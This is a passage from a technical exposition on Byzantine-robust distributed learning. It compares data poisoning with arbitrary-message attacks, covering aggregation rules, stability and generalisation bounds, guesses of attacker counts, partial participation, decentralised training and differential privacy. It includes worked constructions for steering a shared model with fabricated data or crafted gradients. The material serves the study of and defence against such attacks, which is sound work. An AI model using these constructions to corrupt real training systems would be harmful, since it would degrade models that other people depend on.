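The two gradients are $-2$ and $-18$ at $B = 0$, about $-0.02$ and $-0.2$ at $B = 1.9$, and both zero at $B = 2$, so the disagreement shrinks as the workers learn the feature. In terms of $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity (where $B$ is a constant, not the representation), $G$ is zero and the remaining term grows with the honest gradient. The aggregation rule must still have a small enough $\kappa$, and the theorem of Toso and colleagues includes such a condition.

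Their bound on the average squared gradient has terms that fall as $1/\sqrt T$, plus one that does not depend on $T$:

$$\kappa\left(\frac{d_{\text{rep}}}{\tau(n-f)} + \frac{d_{\text{head}}}{\tau}\right)\sigma^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of points in a batch, $d_{\text{rep}}$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ are the numbers of shared and personal parameters, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. The term shrinks with larger batches, and no fixed heterogeneity term remains. The proof assumes that every worker fits its head exactly and draws two fresh batches in each round, so 1,000 rounds with batches of 500 use a million points per worker. Toso and colleagues suggest partitioning or resampling one local dataset in practice, but resampling reintroduces the dependence between model and data that uniform bounds are meant to handle.

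The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it assumes a common $B^*$, which rules out the examples used to prove them. In the hospital example, each hospital's local head could hold its own estimate of the risk from the rash. The four hospitals that had seen the disease would then predict it correctly for their own patients, whatever the server did with their reports. The other sixteen would still predict no risk, because hospitals never share their heads.

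## Corrupted data compared with arbitrary messages

In the hospital example, the Byzantine hospitals invented cases of a disease and then followed the protocol, so an honest hospital could have sent every message they sent. This weaker attack is called data poisoning. The attacker chooses a dataset before training starts, then computes its gradients exactly as the server asks.

A Byzantine worker can do everything a poisoner can, so a guarantee against Byzantine workers also covers poisoners. A guarantee against poisoners may not cover Byzantine workers, because a poisoner has to send true gradients of some data. If no data point has a gradient longer than $C$, a poisoner cannot send a message longer than $C$. Its messages in different rounds also have to fit the same data. It cannot react to what the honest workers send, although the usual definition lets it know the distributions that their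 data come from.

Suppose again that four honest workers hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the server averages the messages it receives. A Byzantine worker that sends $5 - 4\theta$ makes the average $-1$ in every round, so the model grows forever. A poisoner that holds the number $a$ sends $\theta - a$, and the model settles at $(10+a)/5$. Choosing $a = 490$ makes the model settle at 100, but no choice of $a$ keeps it from settling.

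Data poisoning is easier to carry out than a Byzantine attack. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone who can create fake accounts can poison the data, even on a platform that collects all the data centrally. Poisoning is also hard to detect, since the attacker can disclose its whole dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly. If poisoners were much less harmful than Byzantine workers, defending against arbitrary messages could sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily.

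### Turning false gradients into false data

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in one kind of learning system, the two attackers can reach the same models. In personalised learning, each user $i$ has a model $\theta_i$ of their own, and a shared model $w$ ties these together. The system minimises

$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \sum_i R(w, \theta_i),$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between $w$ and $\theta_i$. In each round, users update their own models and send the gradient of their penalty with respect to $w$. The server adds up these gradients and takes a step.

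The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate, and local PAC* learning, which means that if the other users' data are fixed, a user who supplies enough data consistent with some model eventually gets that model as their own. Under these assumptions, one attacker can steer the shared model $w$ to a given target by sending gradients that converge if and only if, for every tolerance, there is a dataset that brings $w$ within that tolerance of the target.

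The proof starts with the gradient the attacker needs to send, finds a model that would produce it, and then finds data that would produce that model. For example, suppose the penalty is $\frac12(w-\theta_i)^2$ and four honest users hold one number $a_i$ each, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with loss $\frac12(\theta_i - a_i)^2$. Each honest user's own model settles halfway between $a_i$ and $w$, so the user sends $(w-a_i)/2$. If the attacker wants $w = 10$, the honest gradients there add up to 15, so the attacker's gradient must converge to $-15$. A user whose own model is 25 would send $10 - 25 = -15$, so the attacker fills its dataset with copies of the number 25. With a hundred copies, $w$ settles at 9.95, and more copies bring it closer to 10. For prediction tasks, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same construction as generating random inputs and labelling them according to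 the desired model.

The theorem covers only attacks whose gradients converge. It also takes the other users' data as given, so an attacker who doesn't know that data has to estimate which dataset to use. The server adds up the gradients without a robust rule, but the theorem allows the penalty $\lambda\|w-\theta_i\|$, under which no user's gradient can be longer than $\lambda$. For fixed $\theta_i$, the $w$ that minimizes the total penalty is their geometric median. Boudou and colleagues' objection that the analysis applies only to ordinary, non-robust training is therefore only partly right. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend a smoothed version of the penalty as a defence. It limits how far an attacker can move the shared model, but the attacker can still use false data to reach every target that converging false gradients can reach.

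### The same limits on training loss

The impossibility proofs for a single shared model use attackers that only corrupt their data, so the same limits hold for data poisoning. When workers send full gradients and heterogeneity is bounded ($B = 0$), robust gradient descent with an ideal rule reaches the limit even against Byzantine workers, so the best long-run guarantee is the same for both kinds of attacker, including constants.

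Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, extended the comparison to noisy gradients, for smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition. They proved that poisoners can force an excess loss of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

and that a trimmed mean combined with local momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its own past gradients, achieves the same order against Byzantine workers.

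They also compared speed. Let $E_0$ be the excess loss at the start. Against poisoners, the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of this floor is at least of order

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon} + \frac L\mu\log\frac{E_0}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $(1+f)/n$ shows how much of the benefit of having many workers remains. With 100 workers and no attackers it is 0.01. Ten poisoners raise it to 0.11, which cancels most of the speedup. The upper bound against Byzantine workers has the same form, with an extra factor of $L/\mu$ in the first term. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that a better lower bound would include $L/\mu$ too. Until someone proves that, it remains possible that Byzantine workers slow training more than poisoners do when $L$ is much larger than $\mu$.

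Corrupted data may also be spread over all workers. If $f$ workers have fully corrupted data and every worker additionally has $b$ bad points out of $m$, the optimal error is of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Suppose 10% of all data points are bad. The error is of order $0.1\,G^2/\mu$ if they are concentrated in 10% of the workers, and of order $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$ if they are spread evenly across workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated corruption is worse in practice because workers' data often differ a lot. By these formulas, evenly spread corruption is worse when all workers draw from one distribution, since $G$ is then close to zero while $\sigma$ is not.

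### When plain averaging does better

These lower bounds let a poisoner invent whole data points. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can only change labels, such as a user who marks spam as legitimate email. A wrong label can do only limited damage in classification. For softmax regression with $K$ classes and non-negative inputs, they proved that a poisoned worker's gradient is always within a distance

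$$A \le 2\sqrt K\,\max_i\|\bar a_i\|$$

of the honest gradient, where $\bar a_i$ is the average input held by worker $i$.

When $A$ is finite, the server's average of all $n$ gradients has an error of at most $\frac fn A$, because the honest workers' deviations from their own mean cancel and only the $f$ poisoned gradients contribute. The one-step inequality from the convergence proof then gives a floor of at most $\left(\frac fn\right)^2A^2$ for the average squared honest gradient.

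Peng and colleagues bound the error of robust rules by $\rho\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. They show that $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $f/(n-2f)$ and 1. It therefore always exceeds $f/n$, so averaging has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. With 40% of workers poisoned, the error floor is of order $0.16A^2$ for averaging and $4\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm without information about which workers are poisoned can do better than order $\left(\frac fn\right)^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$.

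Suppose five honest workers send $-1$, five send $+1$, and a poisoned worker sends $+1$. The honest mean is 0, the plain average is 0.09, the trimmed mean is 0.11 and the median is 1. If the poisoned worker could send 100, the average would be 9.1, while the trimmed mean and median would not change. If all ten honest workers sent $-1$ and the poisoned one sent $+1$, the trimmed mean and median would both be $-1$, while the average would be $-0.82$. Averaging is better only when the poisoned gradient is no more unusual than the honest ones.

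The guarantee for averaging holds even when most workers are poisoned. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half, because the proof of that limit uses two worlds whose right answers are arbitrarily far apart, which is impossible when $A$ is fixed.

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST with ten workers, one of them poisoned. When all workers had similar data, averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. With moderately different data, two other defences, FABA and LFighter, did best. When each worker held a single class, averaging was the most accurate, and the measured $\xi$ was close to $A$. With one class per worker, averaging was also the most accurate for a small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed. Every method in this setting was less accurate than training without an attack. Part of that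 loss was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held the only examples of its class, so none with correct labels remained.

### How much one data point can change the model

The results so far concern the training loss and its gradient. Boudou and colleagues used uniform stability to compare how the two attackers affect the generalisation gap, the expected difference between the honest workers' loss on new data and their loss on the training data.

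Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the final model when the honest workers hold the dataset $S$. The attackers' strategy counts as part of $\mathcal{A}$. Training is $\beta$-uniformly stable if, for any two honest datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one data point, and for every data point $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(S'); z)\big] \le \beta.$$

A stable algorithm cannot have a large generalisation gap. To see this, number the $N = (n-f)m$ honest data points $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and for each $z_k$ draw a fresh point $z'_k$ from the same distribution. Let $S^k$ be $S$ with $z_k$ replaced by $z'_k$. The expected loss on new data is the average of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z'_k)$ over $k$, and the expected training loss is the average of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z_k)$. Since $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are interchangeable, swapping them turns the latter into $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathcal{A}(S^k);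 z'_k)$. The generalisation gap is therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z'_k) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(S^k); z'_k)\big].$$

Each term compares two models whose training data differ in one point, so the gap is at most $\beta$ in absolute value.

**The bound for Byzantine workers.** Suppose that for every data point the loss is convex and $L$-smooth, with gradients of norm at most $C$, and that the learning rate $\gamma$ is at most $1/L$. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps between the models trained on $S$ and on $S'$ from the same starting point. If the server could average the honest gradients exactly, a step on the same data would not increase the distance between the models, because the losses are smooth and convex. The data point that differs between $S$ and $S'$ adds at most $2\gamma C/N$ to this distance per step.

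In each run, the aggregation rule also makes an error. With the stricter definition of $\kappa$, based on the spread in a single direction, this error is at most $\sqrt\kappa$ times the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction. That standard deviation is at most $C$. The two errors may point in opposite directions, so

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + 2\gamma C\left(\sqrt\kappa + \frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right).$$

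Adding up $T$ steps bounds the distance between the final models, and multiplying by $C$ converts it into a difference in loss:

$$\beta \le 2\gamma C^2T\left(\sqrt\kappa + \frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right).$$

More data per worker shrinks the second term but not the first. For SMEA, which averages the subset of $n-f$ vectors with the least spread, $\sqrt\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ as long as $f/n$ stays at least a fixed distance below one half.

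**The bound for poisoners.** A poisoner's data are the same in both runs, so its gradients satisfy the same conditions as honest ones. SMEA may select different workers in the two runs, but the two selections share at least $n-2f$ workers. A step on the shared workers' gradients does not increase the distance between the two runs' models. Each selection has at most $f$ other workers, whose gradients have length at most $C$, so they add at most $2\gamma C\frac{f}{n-f}$ to the distance. The term $\sqrt\kappa$ in the bound on $\beta$ becomes $f/(n-f)$. Boudou and colleagues also prove that poisoners can cause instability of this order.

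### An attack triggered by one data point

To show that Byzantine workers can do more, Boudou and colleagues use the loss $\ell(\theta; z) = z\theta$ with $z$ between $-C$ and $C$. Its gradient is $z$, whatever the model. As in the earlier attack on SMEA, half of the honest workers hold only $C$ and half only $-C$, so the honest mean is 0 and the variance is $C^2$. If $f \ge n/3$, the Byzantine workers send

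$$v = C\left(1 + \frac{n-f}{2\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}\right).$$

Together with $n-2f$ of the workers that send $C$, they form a group with variance $C^2/4$. SMEA selects this group and discards all the workers that send $-C$.

If one data point of an honest worker changes from $C$ to 0, the worker's gradient drops slightly, to $(1-\frac1m)C$. The Byzantine workers notice this and send an enormous number instead, so SMEA discards their messages and averages the honest gradients, which gives about 0. A poisoner could not do this, because it must choose its data before it sees any gradient.

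For $n = 20$, $f = 8$ and $C = 1$, six honest workers send $+1$, six send $-1$, and the eight Byzantine workers send 2.06. SMEA averages the eight Byzantine values with four of the $+1$s and returns 1.71, a longer vector than any honest data point could produce. After the change, SMEA returns almost 0, so after $T$ steps the two models are about $1.71\gamma T$ apart. Against poisoners, the bound is $2\cdot\frac{8}{12}\gamma T$, or $1.33\gamma T$, when each worker has many data points.

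The Byzantine workers can drive the two runs even further apart. SMEA selects them for any $v$ up to about 3.12, and at that value it returns 2.41. If they push the model in the opposite direction after the data point changes, the two runs end up about $4.8\gamma T$ apart, 3.6 times the limit for poisoners.

### How large the separation is

With $n = 20$, the orders of the added instability for convex losses are as follows:

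| Misbehaving workers $f$ | Poisoning, $\frac{f}{n-f}$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$ | What is proven for Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Upper bound only |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Upper bound only |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.82 | Upper and lower bound |

The two rates differ most where the Byzantine one has no matching lower bound. Once $f \ge n/3$, the ratio $f/(n-f)$ is at least one half, so its square root is at most 1.41 times the ratio itself. The rates therefore differ little in this range, and the evidence for a real gap at $f = 8$ comes from the explicit constants above.

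A difference in order appears only as $f$ approaches half of the workers. The lower bound for Byzantine workers is then of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, which grows without limit, while the rate for poisoning stays below 1. If 999 of 2,000 workers misbehave, the first is about 22 and the second is about 1.

When fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, the attack has to be milder. Any group of $n-f$ workers that includes all the Byzantine ones must then contain honest workers of both kinds, which increases its variance, so SMEA rejects the group if the false values are too extreme. Boudou and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $f/(n-2f)$ in this range, which is less than twice $f/(n-f)$, and conjecture that it is tight for gradient descent with SMEA. If so, Byzantine workers are worse than poisoners only by a constant factor when $f < n/3$.

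The lower bounds also apply only to SMEA. Boudou and colleagues expect to be able to adapt their proofs to a similar filtering rule, but they consider rules such as the trimmed mean harder to handle. For non-convex losses, they compare two upper bounds, which can't establish a separation.

A gap in stability is not automatically a gap in generalisation, since $\beta$ is only an upper bound. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case in which the two are proportional. The loss is again $z\theta$, every worker has one data point, and the only random one is equally likely to be 0 or $-C$. Writing $\theta^{(0)}$ and $\theta^{(-C)}$ for the resulting models, the generalisation gap is

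$$\frac{C\,\big(\theta^{(-C)} - \theta^{(0)}\big)}{4(n-f)}.$$

This gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two models. Byzantine workers can therefore cause a larger generalisation gap than any poisoners can, by a factor of order $(n-f)/\sqrt{f(n-2f)}$ when $f \ge n/3$. This expression is 2.1 for $n = 20$ and $f = 8$.

A numerical experiment on this case used 15 workers, five training steps and between one and seven misbehaving workers. Under the worst poisoning attack, the measured gap closely matched the theoretical upper bound. A tailored Byzantine attack caused a much larger gap for every $f$, including values below one third of the workers. The experiment confirms that the attack works on the problem built for it, but it used no real dataset.

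The restriction to one data point per worker matters because, for the loss $z\theta$, the generalisation gap depends on how far the honest sample mean is from the true mean. With 12 honest workers and 10,000 points each, that distance is typically below 0.003 when $C = 1$. In the example with $n = 20$, no attack that SMEA does not filter out can then produce a gap above about $0.007\gamma T$, although one changed data point can still move the model by $1.71\gamma T$ or more. Uniform stability measures the effect of the worst single change to the data, so it may be a poor predictor of the average loss on new data when each worker has many data points.

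### Forcing attackers to commit to their data

A server can also try to limit Byzantine workers to corrupting their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for this. With these cryptographic proofs, a worker could show that its data lie within a permitted range and that it computed its update from a dataset fixed in advance, without revealing the data. They recommend combining the proofs with a robust rule because the data may still be false.

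For SMEA, forcing attackers to commit to their data improves the stability guarantee from order $\sqrt\kappa$ to order $\frac{f}{n-f}$. With one misbehaving worker in twenty, the bound falls from about 0.23 to 0.05, ignoring constants. The true worst case may improve by less, since Boudou and colleagues prove a difference in order only when nearly half of the workers misbehave. Zero-knowledge proofs could also affect the choice of rule. If range checks on inputs and labels bound the size of every possible gradient, then $A$ is finite, as the guarantee for plain averaging requires. Averaging is also as stable under poisoning as it is without attackers, but its training loss can be arbitrarily high if nothing limits what false data can contain.

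## What happens when a premise is dropped

Besides a good aggregation rule, the convergence theorem for robust gradient descent requires that the server knows $f$, that the same workers are Byzantine in every round, that every worker reports in every round, and that all workers trust the server with their gradients. Dropping any of these premises helps the attacker. The theorem also assumes that the server has no data of its own, and dropping that premise would help the server.

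### Guessing the number of Byzantine workers

The proof uses $f$, the number of Byzantine workers, to bound the aggregation error, but in practice the server builds its rule for a guess $\hat f$. If the true number exceeds $\hat f$, the definition of robustness no longer applies to the set of honest workers.

A trimmed mean is no longer robust if the server's estimate $\hat f$ of the number of Byzantine workers is below the true number $f$. With 20 workers and $\hat f = 1$, the server drops the largest and the smallest value and averages the other 18. If two Byzantine workers both send a million while the others send numbers near zero, the server drops only one of the millions, and the average is about 55,600. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that for any $\hat f < f$ there are aggregation rules and problems for which the honest workers'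 loss grows without limit, for any starting point and any constant learning rate, even under the PL condition.

A high guess raises the lower limit on $\kappa$, as noted earlier, and the floor rises with it. Suppose $\hat f$ workers have losses with their minimum at $-1$, and the other $n - \hat f$ have losses of the same curvature with their minimum at 0. As in the hospital example, the rule must ignore the smaller group, so training settles at 0. But the $f$ Byzantine workers may all be in the larger group, behaving perfectly. The honest minimum is then at $-\hat f/(n-f)$. With the curvature scaled so that the honest variance is $G^2$, the squared honest gradient at 0 is

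$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

For $n = 20$, $f = 2$ and $G^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Guess $\hat f$ | Lower bound on the floor |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | the loss may diverge |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.385 |
| 8 | 0.8 |

The paper's upper bound has the same form, but its constants multiply to 7,560, so the two bounds match only up to a constant factor. Neither median uses the guess $\hat f$. But both are robust to any minority of adversarial workers, so the lower bound applies to them with $\hat f = 9$, and their floor in this example is at least 1.

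The same paper trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a trimmed mean and 16 workers, four of which sent random vectors. With moderately different data on each worker, accuracy was 24% when the guessed number of adversarial workers was three, 74% when it was the correct four, and 72% when it was seven. With very different data, raising the guess from four to seven reduced accuracy more, from 55% to 44%. Guessing too high therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when workers hold similar data, but guessing too low by even one can reduce it severely.

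### Workers that change sides

The honest loss is an average over a fixed set of honest workers. If that set changes and workers hold different data, the training objective changes too. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, avoid this by assuming that all workers draw from one distribution. Changes in which workers are honest would then be harmless if honest workers could send exact gradients of the expected loss. They are harmful when gradients are noisy, because the server needs information from past rounds to distinguish a worker that sends biased gradients from an honest one whose gradients are off by chance.

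Consider 100 workers that estimate a mean, each reporting one fresh data point per round. In every round, each worker is Byzantine with probability 0.1, independently of the past. There are two possible worlds:

- Every honest data point is 0, and Byzantine workers report 1.
- An honest data point is 1 with probability $1/9$ and otherwise 0, and Byzantine workers report 0.

In both worlds, each report is 1 with probability 0.1, independently of every other report, so no method can tell the worlds apart, however long it runs and however much past data it stores. The true mean is 0 in one world and $1/9$ in the other, so any estimate is off by at least $1/18$ in at least one of them.

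If the same ten workers were Byzantine throughout, the server could soon tell the two worlds apart. In the first world, those ten would report 1 every time, while an honest worker in the second would report ten 1s in a row with probability $(1/9)^{10}$.

(The number of Byzantine workers fluctuates in this example, so $f$ must leave some room above ten, and more room for longer runs.)

Limited switching is manageable if the method has a short memory. Local momentum usually averages over about $\sqrt T$ rounds, which is 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. A worker that turns honest therefore keeps sending contaminated averages for about 100 rounds. Dorfman and colleagues replace momentum with occasional large batches. In each round the server draws a number $J$, which equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$. Workers send gradients averaged over 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ samples, all at the current model.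 The server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately, which gives $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$, and then uses

$$g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1}),$$

or only $g^0$ if $2^J$ exceeds $T$. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$, so in expectation the differences telescope. What remains is the robust aggregate for the largest permitted batch, about $T$ samples, whose bias is only of order $1/\sqrt T$. For $T = 1{,}024$, a worker computes about 16 sample gradients per round on average, instead of 1,024.

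The factor $2^J$ would also magnify the damage if a worker changed sides partway through a large batch, so the full method adds a filter to guard against this. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the method converges at nearly the same rate as when workers' identities are fixed, as long as switches occur in at most about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ rounds (roughly 100 out of 10,000). Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of switching rounds. An adaptive learning rate also removes the need to know the fraction of Byzantine workers. In exchange, the theorem requires a fixed limit on the noise in every gradient, whereas the usual theory limits only the variance of the noise.

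### When only some workers take part

A server with many workers usually contacts a random sample of them in each round, and the sample can have a Byzantine majority even when most workers are honest. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, a sample of five has a Byzantine majority about 5% of the time. Over 100 rounds, this happens at least once with probability 99.6%, and the Byzantine workers need only one such round to move the model anywhere.

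One remedy is to take larger samples. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that an earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi needs at least three times as many participants as there are Byzantine workers, which would be at least 60 of the 100 here. Their own method instead limits the harm a bad sample can do.

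The server keeps a running estimate of the honest gradient. In most rounds, workers report only how much their gradient changed between the last model and the current one, and the server adds a robust aggregate of these changes to its estimate. Before aggregating, it clips each reported change $x$, which means shortening it to length $\lambda$ if it is longer:

$$\text{clip}_\lambda(x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{\lambda}{\|x\|}\right\}x.$$

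The clipping level $\lambda$ is proportional to the distance the model just moved. On an $L$-smooth loss, a gradient cannot change by more than $L$ times that distance, so clipping at $\lambda = L\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|$ leaves honest messages unchanged. It also limits Byzantine messages to length $\lambda$.

Suppose four honest workers hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model is at $\theta = 5$, and the server has the correct gradient estimate of 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the model moves to 4 and every honest gradient falls by 1. A Byzantine majority can at worst report a rise of 1, which makes the server's estimate 3.5 instead of 1.5, an error of 2. With a learning rate of 0.04, the model moves to 4.9 and the same attack causes an error of 0.2.

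The proof can absorb an error that is proportional to the step. For a learning rate $\gamma$ and a gradient estimate with error $e_t$, smoothness gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\bar g_t\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|e_t\|^2 - \left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}-\frac L2\right)\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|^2.$$

At $\gamma = 1/L$, the last term is zero, so it did not appear in the earlier proof. With a smaller learning rate, the term is negative and its magnitude grows with the squared step, so it can offset errors of that size, but training is slower.

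Errors in the running estimate would still accumulate, so in a small random fraction of rounds the workers send full gradients. The server does not clip these, so a Byzantine majority among the sampled workers could do unlimited damage. If 20 workers are Byzantine, the server must therefore sample more than 40 in these rounds. In ordinary rounds it may contact a single worker, even a Byzantine one. Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses and under the PL condition, and with full participation their bounds match the best earlier ones. They also suggest adding similar clipping to any other robust method, but only as a heuristic supported by experiments.

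### Training without a server

In decentralised training, each worker keeps its own model and exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. There is no longer a single aggregate $R_t$ to analyse, and the proof must also show that the honest workers' models stay close together.

In decentralised training, the position of the Byzantine workers matters as well as their number. Suppose five workers stand in a row, the middle one is Byzantine, and the others hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. The first two can reach the last two only through the Byzantine worker, which can forge or withhold everything that passes. Neither pair can learn what the other holds, so no method can bring all four to the honest mean of 2.5, although only one worker in five is Byzantine. A theorem about decentralised training therefore requires that the honest workers form a connected network without the Byzantine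 ones. Most of a worker's neighbours may also be Byzantine even if Byzantine workers are rare in the whole network.

Byzantine workers can also send different messages to different neighbours. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) shows how workers can run a rule such as MultiKrum without a coordinator and still compute identical results. Every worker signs its messages, so two different messages signed by the same worker for the same round prove misconduct to anyone who sees both. Once honest workers have received the same messages and proofs, they exclude the same offenders and apply the same rule. They must use integer arithmetic because a rounding difference could change which vectors the rule selects. The guarantee covers only agreement within one round, so the shared result is only as accurate as the rule.

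Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, claim more, namely convergence without any error floor. In their comparison of decentralised methods that use noisy gradients, every earlier method with a convergence theorem has an error that never vanishes. They avoid it by identifying the Byzantine workers and cutting them off. The method first runs an existing robust algorithm for a while, to bring the honest models close together. Each worker $j$ then computes two gradients, $g_j^{(1)}$ and $g_j^{(2)}$, on separate halves of some reserved data. Its neighbour $i$ forms a robust average $\hat g_i$ of the first gradients it receives and gives $j$ the score

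$$S_{ij} = \langle g_j^{(1)} - \hat g_i,\; g_j^{(2)} - \hat g_i\rangle.$$

For an honest neighbour, the two deviations are mostly independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour with bad data deviates in the same direction both times. In one dimension, honest deviations of 0.3 and $-0.2$ give a score of $-0.06$, while a neighbour whose gradient is shifted by 5 might deviate by 5.3 and 4.8, for a score of about 25. The full version may weight the directions differently.

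This symmetry also lets each worker choose a threshold. If ten neighbours score above $r$ and two score below $-r$, probably about two of the ten are honest. Each worker uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated honest share is no higher than a target, which was 20% in the experiments, and ignores messages from every neighbour that scores above it. Ordinary decentralised training then continues on the remaining links, with a correction for the workers' now unequal influence. The average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{(n-f)T}$, the same order as without an attack.

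The assumptions make this consistent with the impossibility results. All honest workers draw their data from one distribution. Each Byzantine worker draws from its own fixed distribution, which makes it a poisoner as the term is used here, although some of the experiments also include false gradients. The bad data must also shift the gradient by more than the error in estimating it. A worst-case attacker would not be bound by either condition on Byzantine workers. It could keep its shift within that error, or send good gradients during the single detection phase and bad ones afterwards. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, detection became less reliable and the final error grew when the corrupted data resembled the clean data.

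The theorem also requires a very large network. The proof allows a worker with few Byzantine neighbours to cut off up to $2(\log n)^3$ honest neighbours by mistake. With the 150 workers used in the experiments, this limit is about 250, but each worker has only about 75 neighbours. If each pair of workers is linked with probability one half, the theorem can guarantee that the honest workers stay connected only when there are at least about 5,000 workers.

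### Updates that have to stay private

A robust rule compares the workers' individual messages, and those messages can reveal the data behind them. Differential privacy limits this leakage. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon_{\text p}, \delta_{\text p})$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one data point and any set $A$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A] \le e^{\varepsilon_{\text p}}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A] + \delta_{\text p}.$$

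With $\varepsilon_{\text p} = 0.1$, changing one data point makes any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta_{\text p}$. A smaller $\varepsilon_{\text p}$ gives more privacy. If workers do not trust the server, each clips its update and adds random noise to every coordinate before sending it.

Noise of variance $s^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates of the honest messages adds $ds^2$ to their variance, so the bound on the squared aggregation error in one round rises from about $\kappa G^2$ to $\kappa(G^2 + ds^2)$. Averaging over many honest workers would cancel most of the noise, but a robust rule has to allow for Byzantine workers whose messages look like noisy honest ones.

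Averaging over time does not remove the problem either. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) add noise whose standard deviation grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, because every round reveals a little more about the data. Averaging over $T$ rounds divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt T$, which only cancels that growth.

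In the work that introduced SMEA, Allouah and colleagues called the resulting conflict a trilemma between privacy, robustness and accuracy. For strongly convex losses whose gradients are never longer than $C$, and a fixed amount of data per worker, their long-run error is of order

$$\frac{d}{(n-f)\,\varepsilon_{\text p}^2} + \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text p}^2} + \frac fn\,C^2.$$

The first term comes from privacy alone and shrinks as honest workers join, while the last comes from robustness alone. The middle term appears only when a method needs both, and adding workers does not reduce it if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Going from $\varepsilon_{\text p} = 1$ to $0.1$ multiplies the first two terms by 100. Allouah and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error when both privacy and robustness are required. They turn any private and robust distributed algorithm into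 a private algorithm for data held in one place, then apply a known lower bound for that case.

The assumption of bounded gradients fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows with the distance from the minimum. Islamov and colleagues remove this assumption. In their method, each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a second vector that follows this average in small steps. The worker clips the difference between the two, adds noise, and sends only the result to the server as a correction. Clipping therefore limits the difference without limiting the gradient itself. The server adds up each worker's corrections, using a further momentum parameter to reduce the noise, and applies a robust rule to the totals.

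Their theorem covers smooth non-convex losses and holds with high probability. Apart from constants and logarithms, it bounds the long-run average squared gradient by $\Delta_0(R + R^{2/3})$, where

$$R = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text p}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-f}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa d}}{\varepsilon_{\text p}} + \sqrt\kappa$$

and $\Delta_0$ depends on the starting point. The middle term again combines privacy and robustness. With $n = 100$, $f = 10$ and the ideal $\kappa = 0.125$, it is 3.4 times the first term for any number of parameters.

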